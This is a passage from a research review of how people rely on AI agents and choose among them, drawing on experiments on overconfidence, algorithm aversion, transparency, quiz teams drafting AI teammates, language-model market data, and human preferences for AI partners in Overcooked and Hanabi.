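In this case, both groups would wrongly go against the AI, but for different reasons. The online participants gave the AI nearly enough weight but gave their own information far too much. The radiologists gave their own information about the right weight but largely neglected the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overestimate themselves but be more open to advice. This is only a hypothesis, because the two groups also did different tasks.

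In a more flexible analysis of the online participants, overconfidence also explained most of the shortfall in accuracy. Ideal use of the information would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Correcting their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting their neglect of the AI by only 0.1. In the first experiment, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true, even though the participants had received feedback throughout.

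These results help explain why trust and reliance can be so weakly related. Raising these participants' opinion of the AI would have helped little, because it was already about right. They also relied on the AI in a way that isn't visible in their answers, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when its predicted probability was 50%. This reduced the quality of their own information only slightly.

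The researchers then estimated how accurate people would be with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements, 13 percentage points more than GPT-4o. People who saw its probabilities and made the final decisions would be right on 83.0%, 9 points more than with GPT-4o. They would do more than three points worse than the new model alone, whereas people using GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4o alone.

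This estimate assumes that people would respond to a probability from GPT-5.6 Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024. They may take it more seriously if they know that the newer model is better. GPT-5.6 Sol's true accuracy is also probably higher than measured, because when the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors, 12 had a wrong or ambiguous reference answer.

### Algorithm aversion

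Some people stop using a good agent after they see it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, participants who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

Losing some confidence in an agent after an error is reasonable, but the user should stop following it only if it no longer seems better than the alternative. Suppose a user who is right 70% of the time estimates an agent's accuracy at 85%, and gives that estimate the weight of ten observed cases. One error lowers the estimate to about 77%, which is still above the user's own accuracy, so the user should still follow the agent.

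There is some evidence that people react more strongly to an algorithm's mistakes than to other people's. In one of the three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people gave less weight to later advice after receiving bad advice, and the drop was larger when the advice came from an algorithm than when it came from a crowd. Yet in all three experiments, people relied more on the algorithm than on the crowd as questions became harder, so people can react more strongly to an algorithm's errors without avoiding algorithms in general.

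*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also disputes that people are generally averse to algorithms. In more recent experiments, participants had many chances to decide, case by case, whether to use the AI. They considered their own confidence, the AI's stated confidence and its overall performance, and their strategies were close to the best possible. Some could adjust their reliance even without feedback by checking the AI against answers they were sure of.

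Agarwal and colleagues' participants also decided case by case, but their results look less impressive. Part of the difference depends on how reliance is measured. In the second experiment, the AI's probabilities raised participants' accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points, roughly 60% of the benefit available to them. The remaining shortfall of 2.2 points is small next to an accuracy of about 73%, so by that measure one could call their reliance close to ideal.

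*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, which reviews this research, reports that resistance to AI advice varies with factors such as the task and the user's expertise, and that some people prefer algorithmic advice to human judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they had even slight control over it. This control could help if people would otherwise abandon the algorithm, but their adjustments can also make its answers worse.

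### When one AI does two tasks

An agent's mistakes on one task can reduce reliance on it for another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to forecast how much water two fictional crops would need. For one crop, participants were given the helpful rule of focusing on wind speed and ignoring temperature. For the other, they had to work out the pattern themselves.

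Participants first saw 20 simulated forecasts by an AI for each crop, then made 10 practice forecasts with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted, they made their own forecast and chose whether to replace it with the AI's, which they could not see. Some had an AI that made the best possible forecasts for both crops. Others had one that was equally good for one crop but made large errors for the other.

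The table gives the share of forecasts that participants delegated to the AI for a crop on which it performed as well as possible. In the "steady" version, the crop's actual water needs always varied a little at random. In the "occasional" version, they usually followed the formula exactly but sometimes differed greatly from it.

| Crop and type of random variation | AI also good at the other crop | AI poor at the other crop |
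|---|---|---|
| Easy, steady | 46% | 35% |
| Easy, occasional | 52% | 41% |
| Hard, steady | 78% | 73% |
| Hard, occasional | 71% | 82% |

Participants delegated about 11 points less on the easy crop when the AI was poor at the hard one. The AI's average error on the easy crop was about 2.5 units, compared with 8 or 9 for participants, so almost everyone would have done better by always delegating. But the stakes were low. In the first row's group with the better AI, the average difference was worth about 38p, and only one of the ten rounds counted towards the bonus.

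Erlei and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. An AI's poor forecasts for one crop could be a reasonable warning about its forecasts for another, but participants had already seen 30 of its forecasts for the easy crop. In the "occasional" version, participants delegated less when the AI was poor at the hard crop, even though their estimates of its accuracy on the easy crop were not clearly lower. But they also rated the AI as less trustworthy overall, which may have affected their choices.

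In the "steady" version, the AI's errors on the easy crop made no clear difference to delegation on the hard crop. In the "occasional" version, they increased delegation on the hard crop from 71% to 82%, which the researchers had not expected. The AI's good forecasts may have looked better beside its bad ones, but the result needs to be replicated.

Participants also adjusted how much they delegated when the AI was poor at the task. On the easy crop, those who were more accurate than the AI delegated only 10 to 20% of their forecasts, while those who were less accurate still delegated about 55%. This was roughly right, although the less accurate group should have delegated more. On the hard crop, everyone delegated less, including people who were still less accurate than the AI. Having a rule for the easy crop seems to have helped people judge their own accuracy.

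### The same accuracy with different errors

Two agents with the same accuracy can warrant different kinds of reliance. Suppose a machine develops a fault in 20 of 100 hours. One alarm misses ten of the faults but never gives a false alarm, while another catches every fault but also sounds in ten hours when nothing is wrong. Both are right in 90% of hours. An operator should always respond to the first alarm, and also check the machine during silent hours, because 11% of them have a fault. With the second, the operator can relax while the alarm is silent but may want to confirm a fault before shutting down the machine, because one alarm in three is false.

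A single reliance score would not show whether the operator had adapted correctly to either alarm. Pharmer and colleagues point out that false alarms may damage trust more than misses because they are easier to notice. An operator who ignores a false alarm and finds nothing wrong knows that the alarm was wrong, while a missed fault may stay hidden for hours. But the evidence on whether people react differently to an algorithm's misses and false alarms is mixed, according to Erlei and colleagues.

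One experiment compared an AI that made frequent small errors in crop forecasts with a version that made rare large ones. The researchers designed both versions to have about the same average error when the AI was as good as possible for both crops. Participants delegated 46% of forecasts for the easy crop when errors were frequent and small, and 52% when they were rare and large. For the hard crop, the figures were 78% and 71%. Neither difference was statistically significant in the basic analysis, but the hard-crop difference became significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' attitudes to risk and skill with numbers.

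The difference on the hard crop seems to come more from participants' self-confidence than from their opinions of the AI. Steady random variation meant that they almost never saw a perfect forecast, and they were less confident in their own forecasts for that crop. The variation made the participants' task harder too, so the experiment is a weak test of how people react to an agent's errors.

### Does transparency help?

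Designers often try to improve reliance by showing how an agent reached its advice. Pharmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which such transparency greatly improved people's accuracy with automation, on average, and also made them rely on it more. People could have become more accurate by following the agent more often or by recognising more of its errors. The difference matters because following a poor agent more often makes results worse.

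In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles in 120 simulated missions, with advice from an aid that was 65% or 90% reliable. Everyone could see the aid's scores for each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. Half had a more transparent aid that also showed how hazards such as thunderstorms had changed those scores, which made its mistakes easier to find.

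The extra information led to faster and more accurate decisions. People tended to reject more of the right advice when it came from the 65% aid, and the extra information removed this effect. But it did not stop them from accepting more of the wrong advice when it came from the 90% aid. A likely reason is that people check a reliable agent less, so they don't use the information that would reveal its errors. Checking less can be sensible, because a check is worth less when errors are rare.

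The aid counted as reliable only when its information was accurate, but it sometimes recommended the right vehicle based on wrong information. The less reliable aid may therefore have recommended the right vehicle more than 65% of the time, so it is hard to compare with the 70% threshold.

In the ship experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students followed the aid more, and avoided collisions by a wider margin, when the instructions explained which factors it considered. But the comparison group came from an earlier experiment by Wickens and colleagues, in which the aid did not consider the navigation rules. The new aid did, so students might have accepted its advice more readily even without an explanation. In a later experiment, the researchers showed half of the students how confident the aid was in each recommendation, but this did not help.

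Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews suggests that some information helps people choose when to follow an AI. Participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heat map of the words behind its answer, although their reliance losses were similar. But the AI was so much better than the participants that nearly every group would have done better by always following it. In the experiment with law school questions, explanations did not clearly reduce either kind of loss.

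*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether additional information improves reliance. Participants received advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. Reliance counted as appropriate when participants followed right advice or corrected wrong advice. This happened in 61.8% of cases when participants saw only the overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input.

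Almost all of this improvement came from agreeing with the AI more often. Participants did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. When they overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Always agreeing would have raised appropriate reliance to 75%. The same increase in agreement would have made their decisions worse if the AI had been less accurate than they were.

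## Do people choosing among several agents pick the best?

When quiz players drafted AI teammates, they tended to pick the better ones first, but the evidence doesn't show that they preferred the best one. Price, speed and habit also affect which language model people choose, so their choices are only a rough guide to which model they think performs best.

### The cost of spreading reliance

Suppose a user has three agents that are right on 80, 70 and 60% of tasks, and none of them has a speciality. Someone who always uses the best agent gets 80% of tasks right. Someone who divides the tasks in proportion to accuracy gives the agents 38, 33 and 29% of them, and gets only 71% right:

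(80² + 70² + 60²) / (80 + 70 + 60) ≈ 71

Picking an agent at random each time would give 70% accuracy, so choosing agents in proportion to their accuracy gains only one point. In general, the gain over random choice is the variance of the agents' accuracies divided by their mean, here 67/70. The user's reliance is proportional to accuracy, so the correlation between the two is 1. Reporting only this correlation would hide the nine points lost compared with always using the best agent.

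A real user must first find out which agent is best. If she tries each one on ten different tasks and then keeps the one with the best record, her average accuracy on later tasks will be about 75%, because ten tasks are often too few to identify the best agent. Some of the shortfall from 80% is therefore unavoidable, and it is sensible to spread tasks among the agents at first.

### Drafting AI teammates

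In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose among AI agents in two quiz tournaments, one in person and one online. The 23 players, all experienced in quiz competitions, formed nine teams and played 24 matches with AI agents as teammates. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30 to 80%. Nicknames such as "Magicarp" hid which models the agents used, so players had to judge the agents by watching them play.

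Each match had two kinds of question. In a "tossup", a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt, or "buzz", to answer. The team that answered correctly then got a three-part "bonus" question, which its members worked on together.

Before each round of the in-person tournament, every team drafted two agents. Teams picked in order from lowest score to highest, then in reverse for their second agent. No two teams could have the same agent in a round. Online, the two opposing teams held a separate draft before each match.

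The researchers used these picks to give each agent an Elo rating, a score used in chess that rises when a player beats others. They then used a rank correlation to compare the agents' order by rating with their order by performance. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure of performance | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Points on tossups | 0.81 | 0.60 |
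| Points on bonuses | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Points on both combined | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Share of buzzes that were right | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Teams drafted the agents roughly in order of performance, but each tournament had only eight agents, so the correlations are very uncertain. A common approximation for the 95% interval of a correlation *r* among *n* agents is:

tanh(artanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*n* − 3))

For the combined points, this gives a range of 0.12 to 0.95 in person and −0.23 to 0.91 online. The in-person result is good evidence of a relationship, which could be anywhere from weak to almost perfect. The online result alone is compatible with no relationship.

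Even a true rank correlation of 0.76 would not mean that teams preferred the best agent. The correlation would also be 0.76 if teams most preferred the second-best agent, followed by the third-best, the fourth-best, the best, and then the fifth, eighth, seventh and sixth.

The draft is also an imperfect record of what teams believed. A team that picked late had to choose from what was left, and each round had a theme, such as music, that could favour a different agent. Players at the in-person event talked more about the agents, which may help explain the higher correlations there. Talking could have helped them pool what they knew, but it also means their picks were not independent.

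The two tournaments may not provide independent evidence about agents. Gor and colleagues count 16 agents, but their appendix describes eight systems, each with one agent for tossups and another for bonuses, so the same eight systems probably played in both tournaments. Teams also had to draft a system's two agents together, even if one was much better than the other.

### Muting a poor teammate

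A correct tossup answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team 5 points and barred everyone on it from answering that question. Teams could therefore "mute" an AI teammate, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the match, though they still saw its suggestions on bonus questions. One team did this after an agent answered a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the right answer was Christ.

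An agent that is right on a fraction *a* of its early buzzes earns an average of 10*a* − 5(1 − *a*), or 15*a* − 5, points per buzz. An agent that is right half the time averages 2.5 points. A strong team that would average 4 points on the same questions without the agent should mute it, but a weak team that would average 1 point should let it play.

Teams muted agents less when the agents had recently been accurate, and recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of their decisions. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams earned more points than they would have without muting. These eight achieved 79% of the gain from an ideal policy based on knowing every question and every AI answer in advance. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points that its agents would have won.

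Only 9% of muting decisions came at the ideal moment, while 73% came too late and 18% too early. The timing was less bad than these figures suggest, because a team has to see an agent make some mistakes before it has a reason to mute it. The 79% figure is a better measure of the teams' judgment because it reflects how much they lost through bad timing. It is still an estimate, since nobody could know whether a human teammate would have answered correctly when an agent buzzed early and got the answer wrong.

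It is less clear whether teams erred more by muting too late or too early. Gor and colleagues report that teams muted too early by an average of 3.4 questions, but this conflicts with their other figures. If 18% of the decisions were early by an average of 9.8 questions, and the rest were on time or late, the overall average could be at most 1.8 questions early.

### Choosing between two answers

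On bonus questions, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw an answer from each of its two AI teammates, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave its final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59% of the time. At least one of the two AIs was right on 78% of questions, but the teams' final answers were right on 82%. Teams sometimes knew an answer that both AIs had missed, and sometimes worked out one that neither the team nor the AIs had given at first.

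The teams also got better at picking the right answer when the AIs disagreed. Their success rate rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament, and it improved most clearly on the hardest questions. Gor and colleagues take this as evidence of learning, which is plausible, but the later rounds had different questions, and the knockout playoffs eliminated weaker teams before the end.

One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings to see how teams chose. The table covers 307 cases in which a team revised its answer with help from the AIs, excluding cases in which the team adopted an answer both AIs had given. In every case covered, the team or at least one AI had the right answer.

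| Main reason for the choice | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Team's own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| AI's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50% |
| AI's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| AI's stated confidence | 11 | 55% |

Teams rarely chose an answer because they thought one agent was generally better. They mostly used their own knowledge to compare the two answers, and this worked well. Someone who can judge the answers has less need to know which agent is best, but a user who delegates a task without seeing the output must choose an agent based on its record.

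Stated confidence was a poor guide because the agents did not use the same scale. An agent that stated 90% confidence could be right less often than one that stated 80%. But only 11 choices were based mainly on confidence, so the 55% figure is imprecise.

The researchers also measured 57 features of the explanations to see which ones predicted the teams' choices. The presence of quotation marks predicted the choice with 70% accuracy, and similarity in meaning to the question did so with 66% accuracy. Both were weak signs that the answer was right. Understanding of the question (76%) and coherent reasoning (72%) were better signs, but they hardly predicted what teams chose.

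Part of this contrast may come from how the researchers rated the explanations. They used GPT-4o to score understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher scores when it recognised a right answer. The teams had no such help. One feature, whether the explanation cited specific clues as evidence, predicted both the right answer and the teams' choice. In one match, an AI confirmed a team's answer with 95% confidence, but the team switched to the other AI's answer, which was right, because its explanation cited the question more closely.

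An AI's agreement could also mislead teams. In 31 cases, one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, and the team failed to switch in 20 of them (64.5%). Teams that began with a wrong answer failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of cases, and these 20 account for about half of those failures. Teams gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases. In the published conference version, Gor and colleagues give slightly lower percentages of 60.7%, 3.7% and 1.5%.

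The agents used older models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would probably answer more of these questions correctly, leaving fewer mistakes for players to learn from. The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI, so the differences between agents may have been easier to see than in everyday use.

### When several agents beat the best one

Users can do better than always using the agent that is most accurate overall if they can tell which agent suits which task or can combine the agents' answers. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of coding tasks and 70% of legal ones, and another is the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of task, either agent alone gets 80% right, but a user who matches agents to tasks gets 90% right.

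Combining answers can also help. If three agents answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote among agents that are 80, 75 and 75% accurate is right 86% of the time. But if the agents are 80, 70 and 60% accurate, the vote is right 79% of the time, slightly less often than the best agent alone. The vote is more accurate than the best agent when the best agent's odds of being right are lower than the other two agents' odds multiplied together. The best agent's odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, while the product of the others' odds is 9 to 1 in the first case and 3.5 to 1 in the second.

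Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people benefit from several advisers. In their first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs, all 70% accurate. Some predicted a person's income, some whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

Three AIs were better than one on two tasks. Mean accuracy on income rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not clearly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been unrelated, following the majority would have given 78% accuracy with three AIs and 84% with five. But people did not always follow the majority, and the AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

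People relied much more on advice when the AIs agreed. In the income task with three AIs, people who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three AIs gave it, but only 46% of the time when two did. But people who began with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when two were.

People can reasonably trust an answer more when more AIs agree on it. If three 70% accurate AIs make unrelated errors, they are right 93% of the time when they all agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time when they split two to one. Shared errors make agreement less informative, and users usually can't see how much the AIs have in common. Two products built on the same language model may agree because they make the same mistake.

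The most accurate agent may not be the best partner for a particular person. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) cites earlier research in which the agent that was most accurate on its own did not always produce the best results with a human. For example, suppose a lawyer answers contract questions herself, with 90% accuracy, and delegates all her tax questions. An agent that is 60% accurate on contracts and 90% accurate on tax will serve her better than one that is 80% accurate on both, even though the first agent's average is only 75%.

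### Trust that spreads between aids

To choose well, people must also judge each agent separately. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the aids as a unit. This tendency is known as system-wide trust, which *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes as seeing several aids as one entity, so that an unreliable aid lowers trust in those nearby.

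Suppose a cockpit has four aids, three of them always right and one right 70% of the time. A pilot who judges them as one system might estimate that each is right 92.5% of the time. The pilot would then waste time checking the three good aids and check the bad one too little.

*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews the evidence on whether one poor automated aid lowers people's trust in good ones. Lee and Moray's experiments in the 1990s, with a simulated pasteurisation plant, found that trust in one part of the plant could change without affecting trust in the others. But Rice and Geels (2010) and several later studies, with aviation gauges, drones and transport systems, found that one poor aid did lower trust in good ones. Feedback on each aid did not fully prevent this, and in one study, making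 four drones different in colour, shape and size did not prevent it.

Experience may partly explain the difference. Lee and Moray's participants used the system over several days, while most later studies lasted less than an hour. Many of the later tasks were also demanding, which may have left people too busy to keep track of each aid.

Lopez and colleagues tested whether separate voices would help. They asked 82 students to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or with a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different one, with its own name and voice, for each room. The lights in all four rooms worked perfectly for 12 trials. For the next 48 trials, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time, while the others stayed perfect. The table shows mean trust from 0 to 100, and the share of trials in which students used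 the automation.

| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living-room lights | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms' lights | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Use in the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use in the other rooms | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

The poor component did not lower trust in the good ones in either group, and in the one-voice group, trust in the other rooms rose. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as a form of system-wide trust, because a failure in one room changed ratings of the others. They also discuss the possibility that these students were correcting ratings that had been far too low. The other rooms had never failed, so a trust rating of 65 was closer to their true performance than 46.

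Students used the living-room automation less after it began to fail, and this did not clearly depend on the number of voices. They could therefore rely less on a bad component whether or not it had its own voice. But the task was easy, and they were very confident that they could do it by hand. The result may not apply to a pilot who has four gauges to watch and no time to check them all.

### Comparisons with earlier agents

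A user's opinion of an agent can also depend on which other agents they have used. Moradinezhad and Solovey (2021), in *Investigating Trust in Interaction with Inconsistent Embodied Virtual Agents*, gave 35 people two sets of 50 general-knowledge questions. Each set had its own animated face, which reacted on screen to each possible answer. A helpful agent gave its biggest smile and nod to the right answer on 80% of questions, and an unhelpful one did so on 20%.

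People rated a helpful agent much higher if their other agent had been unhelpful. On a trust scale from 10 to 70, people who had two helpful agents gave the second an average of 36, while those who had an unhelpful agent first gave it about 56, as inferred from the published averages. The second agent behaved the same way for both groups. People also gave a helpful first agent a higher final rating if the second was unhelpful.

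Trust ratings differed by 20 points, but how often people chose the second agent's preferred answer did not clearly depend on the first agent. Only about nine people had each combination of agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

People can still choose well despite these comparisons. Someone who has used a good agent and a bad one only needs to rank them correctly, and the contrast may make that easier. But comparing ratings from people who previously used different agents can be misleading. A mediocre agent whose users came from a terrible one could get higher scores than a better agent whose users came from an excellent one.

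### Choosing between language models

Many people who use language models don't deliberately choose between them. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 introduced automatic routing in ChatGPT, which could send harder questions to a "reasoning" model that works for longer before it answers. Willison (2025) quotes figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day afterwards rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

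Willison concludes that very few people used the old menu to pick a stronger model. Some may have had limited access to the stronger models or preferred a fast answer, but many probably didn't know they could choose. The Decoder reports that most users don't know that models differ in ability, and that those who do often can't tell which model suits which question.

According to a source quoted by The Decoder, ChatGPT's automatic routing reduced its number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. If so, giving people a more capable model made some of them use the product less. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone who wants a synonym gains nothing from a model that takes two minutes to answer.

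More engaged users often use more than one assistant. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed AI chat users in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit. Of the 170 people who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Their reasons differed by assistant and included ChatGPT's interface, the quality of Claude's answers and other people's recommendations of DeepSeek.

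Habit also seems to matter. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those who started with a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit and default choices, but people who started elsewhere may also have had different needs.

Market data show what people choose when they pay. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can send requests to models from many companies, so switching is fairly easy. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure and found that no model dominated across all uses. Over time, more firms used several models, but most still concentrated on one, which suggests that they were experimenting before settling on a favourite. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that developers quickly adopted some new models but disagreed about which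 model was best for coding.

Buyers moved towards more capable models during 2025. The median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44, according to a later version of the study by Demirer and colleagues, quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Buyers kept up with progress to some extent, but they didn't necessarily pick the best model available, since the whole range was improving.

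Price complicates the comparison. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models, which only their developers can distribute, handled about 80% of all tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. The study estimated that moving work to open models could save about $25 billion a year.

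Paying more for the closed model could still make sense. Suppose a task uses 10,000 tokens, and the closed model is right 90% of the time and the open one 81%. The closed model costs about 1.6 cents more per task, so it is the better choice if a mistake would cost the user more than about 18 cents. The cheaper model may be better for sorting millions of routine messages, but the difference in price is trivial for a legal contract.

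*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also reports that the big four US laboratories' closed models handled 23% of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, although their total use was still growing. Developers can therefore change models on a large scale within a year. But one automated program can use more tokens than thousands of people, and cheap models attract that kind of work, so the fall in share doesn't show that developers trusted the closed models less.

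When a question has no right answer, people may judge an agent by whether it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read responses from three AI advisers, then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing how they would handle them. Preferences shifted towards advisers whose recommended decisions matched participants' values, and away from an adviser that gave reasons they shared but recommended a different decision. Participants had no scores to consult, so an adviser's past decisions were the most direct evidence of what it would recommend next.

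## What people prefer in AI game partners besides the score

People usually prefer AI game partners that help them score more, but the score explains only part of their preference. They also like partners whose moves make sense to them and partners that don't take points from them. In one experiment, three people strongly preferred one partner even though they had scored far more with the other.

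Cooperative games make a clean test because the score is exact and researchers can swap one agent for another without changing the rules. Researchers also decide who plays with which agent, whereas teams in the quiz tournaments drafted their own. Because a person and an agent earn the score together, an agent's performance here means how many points people score with it, which can differ greatly from how many it scores with a copy of itself.

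### Sharing a kitchen

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for each dish they deliver. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues asked 114 people to play 20 one-minute rounds of a simplified version with several AI partners. Participants earned 10 cents for each dish. After every two rounds, they said which of the last two partners they preferred.

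The agents differed mainly in their training partners. One had trained with itself, one in a group of 32 agents, and one with a model of human play. The new agent had trained with 32 partners at beginner, intermediate and expert level, so it had been exposed to many styles of play.

People delivered the most dishes with the new agent and preferred it to each of the others. The difference in dishes was very clear (p < 0.001 in each comparison), but the preference over the agent trained with a model of human play was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Participants gave one preference for every two rounds, so the study had less data on preferences than on dishes.

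The number of dishes did not explain every preference. People did about equally well with the group-trained agent and the one trained with a model of human play, but they clearly preferred the latter (p = 0.003). Some participants complained of partners that got "stuck" until the participant moved out of the way. A blocked path both lowers the score and annoys people, so it is hard to separate these effects on preference.

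In most later experiments, people preferred the higher-scoring partner. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people ranked three partners. They averaged 476 points with the best one, and 48 of them ranked it first. They averaged 370 and 356 points with the other two, which 8 and 10 people ranked first. Some of those 18 people may have scored higher themselves with the partner they chose.

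In *CooT* (2025), 36 people each played Overcooked with four partners. Half of them most preferred the partner designed to adapt to them, which also performed best. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) compared two partners in several kitchens, and people preferred the higher-scoring partner in all but one kitchen. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a study with 119 participants, the new agent achieved higher team scores than both alternatives, but its trust ratings were clearly higher than those of only one.

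All these papers introduce a new training method, and researchers may be more likely to publish a method that does better on both score and human preference. The papers are therefore better evidence that people notice a large gain in score than of how often score and preference disagree.

### The first Hanabi experiment

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a hint to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Players can't otherwise communicate, so they have to work out why their partner gave a hint or discarded a card.

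Agents that train together often develop private conventions that other partners can't follow. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that learned agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired. A later agent averaged 24 points with a copy of itself but 9.2 with people.

For *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot followed rules written by a programmer. Other-Play had learned the game by trial and error, with a method meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

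Participants strongly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, although the two agents' scores did not clearly differ. They trusted SmartBot more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Novices rated the two agents about the same, but self-described experts rated Other-Play much lower than novices did. One frustrated player said of Other-Play, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

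Some people preferred SmartBot even though they scored higher with Other-Play. Three participants reached 24 points in at least one game with Other-Play, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

### Eight agents and 241 players

The 2021 experiment had only two agents, so it could not show which features of an agent people liked. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was practice. Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score.

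After each set of games, participants rated their teamwork with the agent, whether each understood the other's intentions, whether they trusted it to do the right thing, how predictable it was, and how well the team would do in future. The researchers summed these answers into a teamwork rating from 0 to 35. They also had the agents play many games with one another to see whether a developer could predict the ratings without testing the agents on people.

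The table gives each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. One of the eight agents made random moves, and its values were so extreme that the researchers also calculated the correlations without it.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
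| Variety of moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Variety of responses to the partner's moves | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Dependence on the partner's last move (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The pair's score explained about 12% of the variation in ratings across all eight agents, and 4% without the random one. Siu and colleagues point out that several measures from games between agents predicted ratings better than the score people achieved with the agents. The paper's appendix gives 0.32 instead of 0.23 for variety of responses, which would strengthen this point.

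The comparison is somewhat biased against the score. Each person's score came from only three games, so it depended heavily on the cards and on the person's own skill. The other measures were averages over many games, with one value per agent, so they varied much less by chance.

Having one value per agent also limits how high a correlation can be. If *s* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between agents, then:

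correlation with individual ratings = correlation with agents' average ratings × √*s*

If *s* were 16%, for example, a measure that perfectly predicted the agents' average ratings would have a correlation of only 0.4 with individual ratings. Variety of moves, which has a correlation of 0.30 with individual ratings, would then have a correlation of 0.75 with the averages. But with only seven agents, the 95% interval for that correlation would run from about 0 to 0.96. The study has many players but too few agents to show which of these measures matters most.

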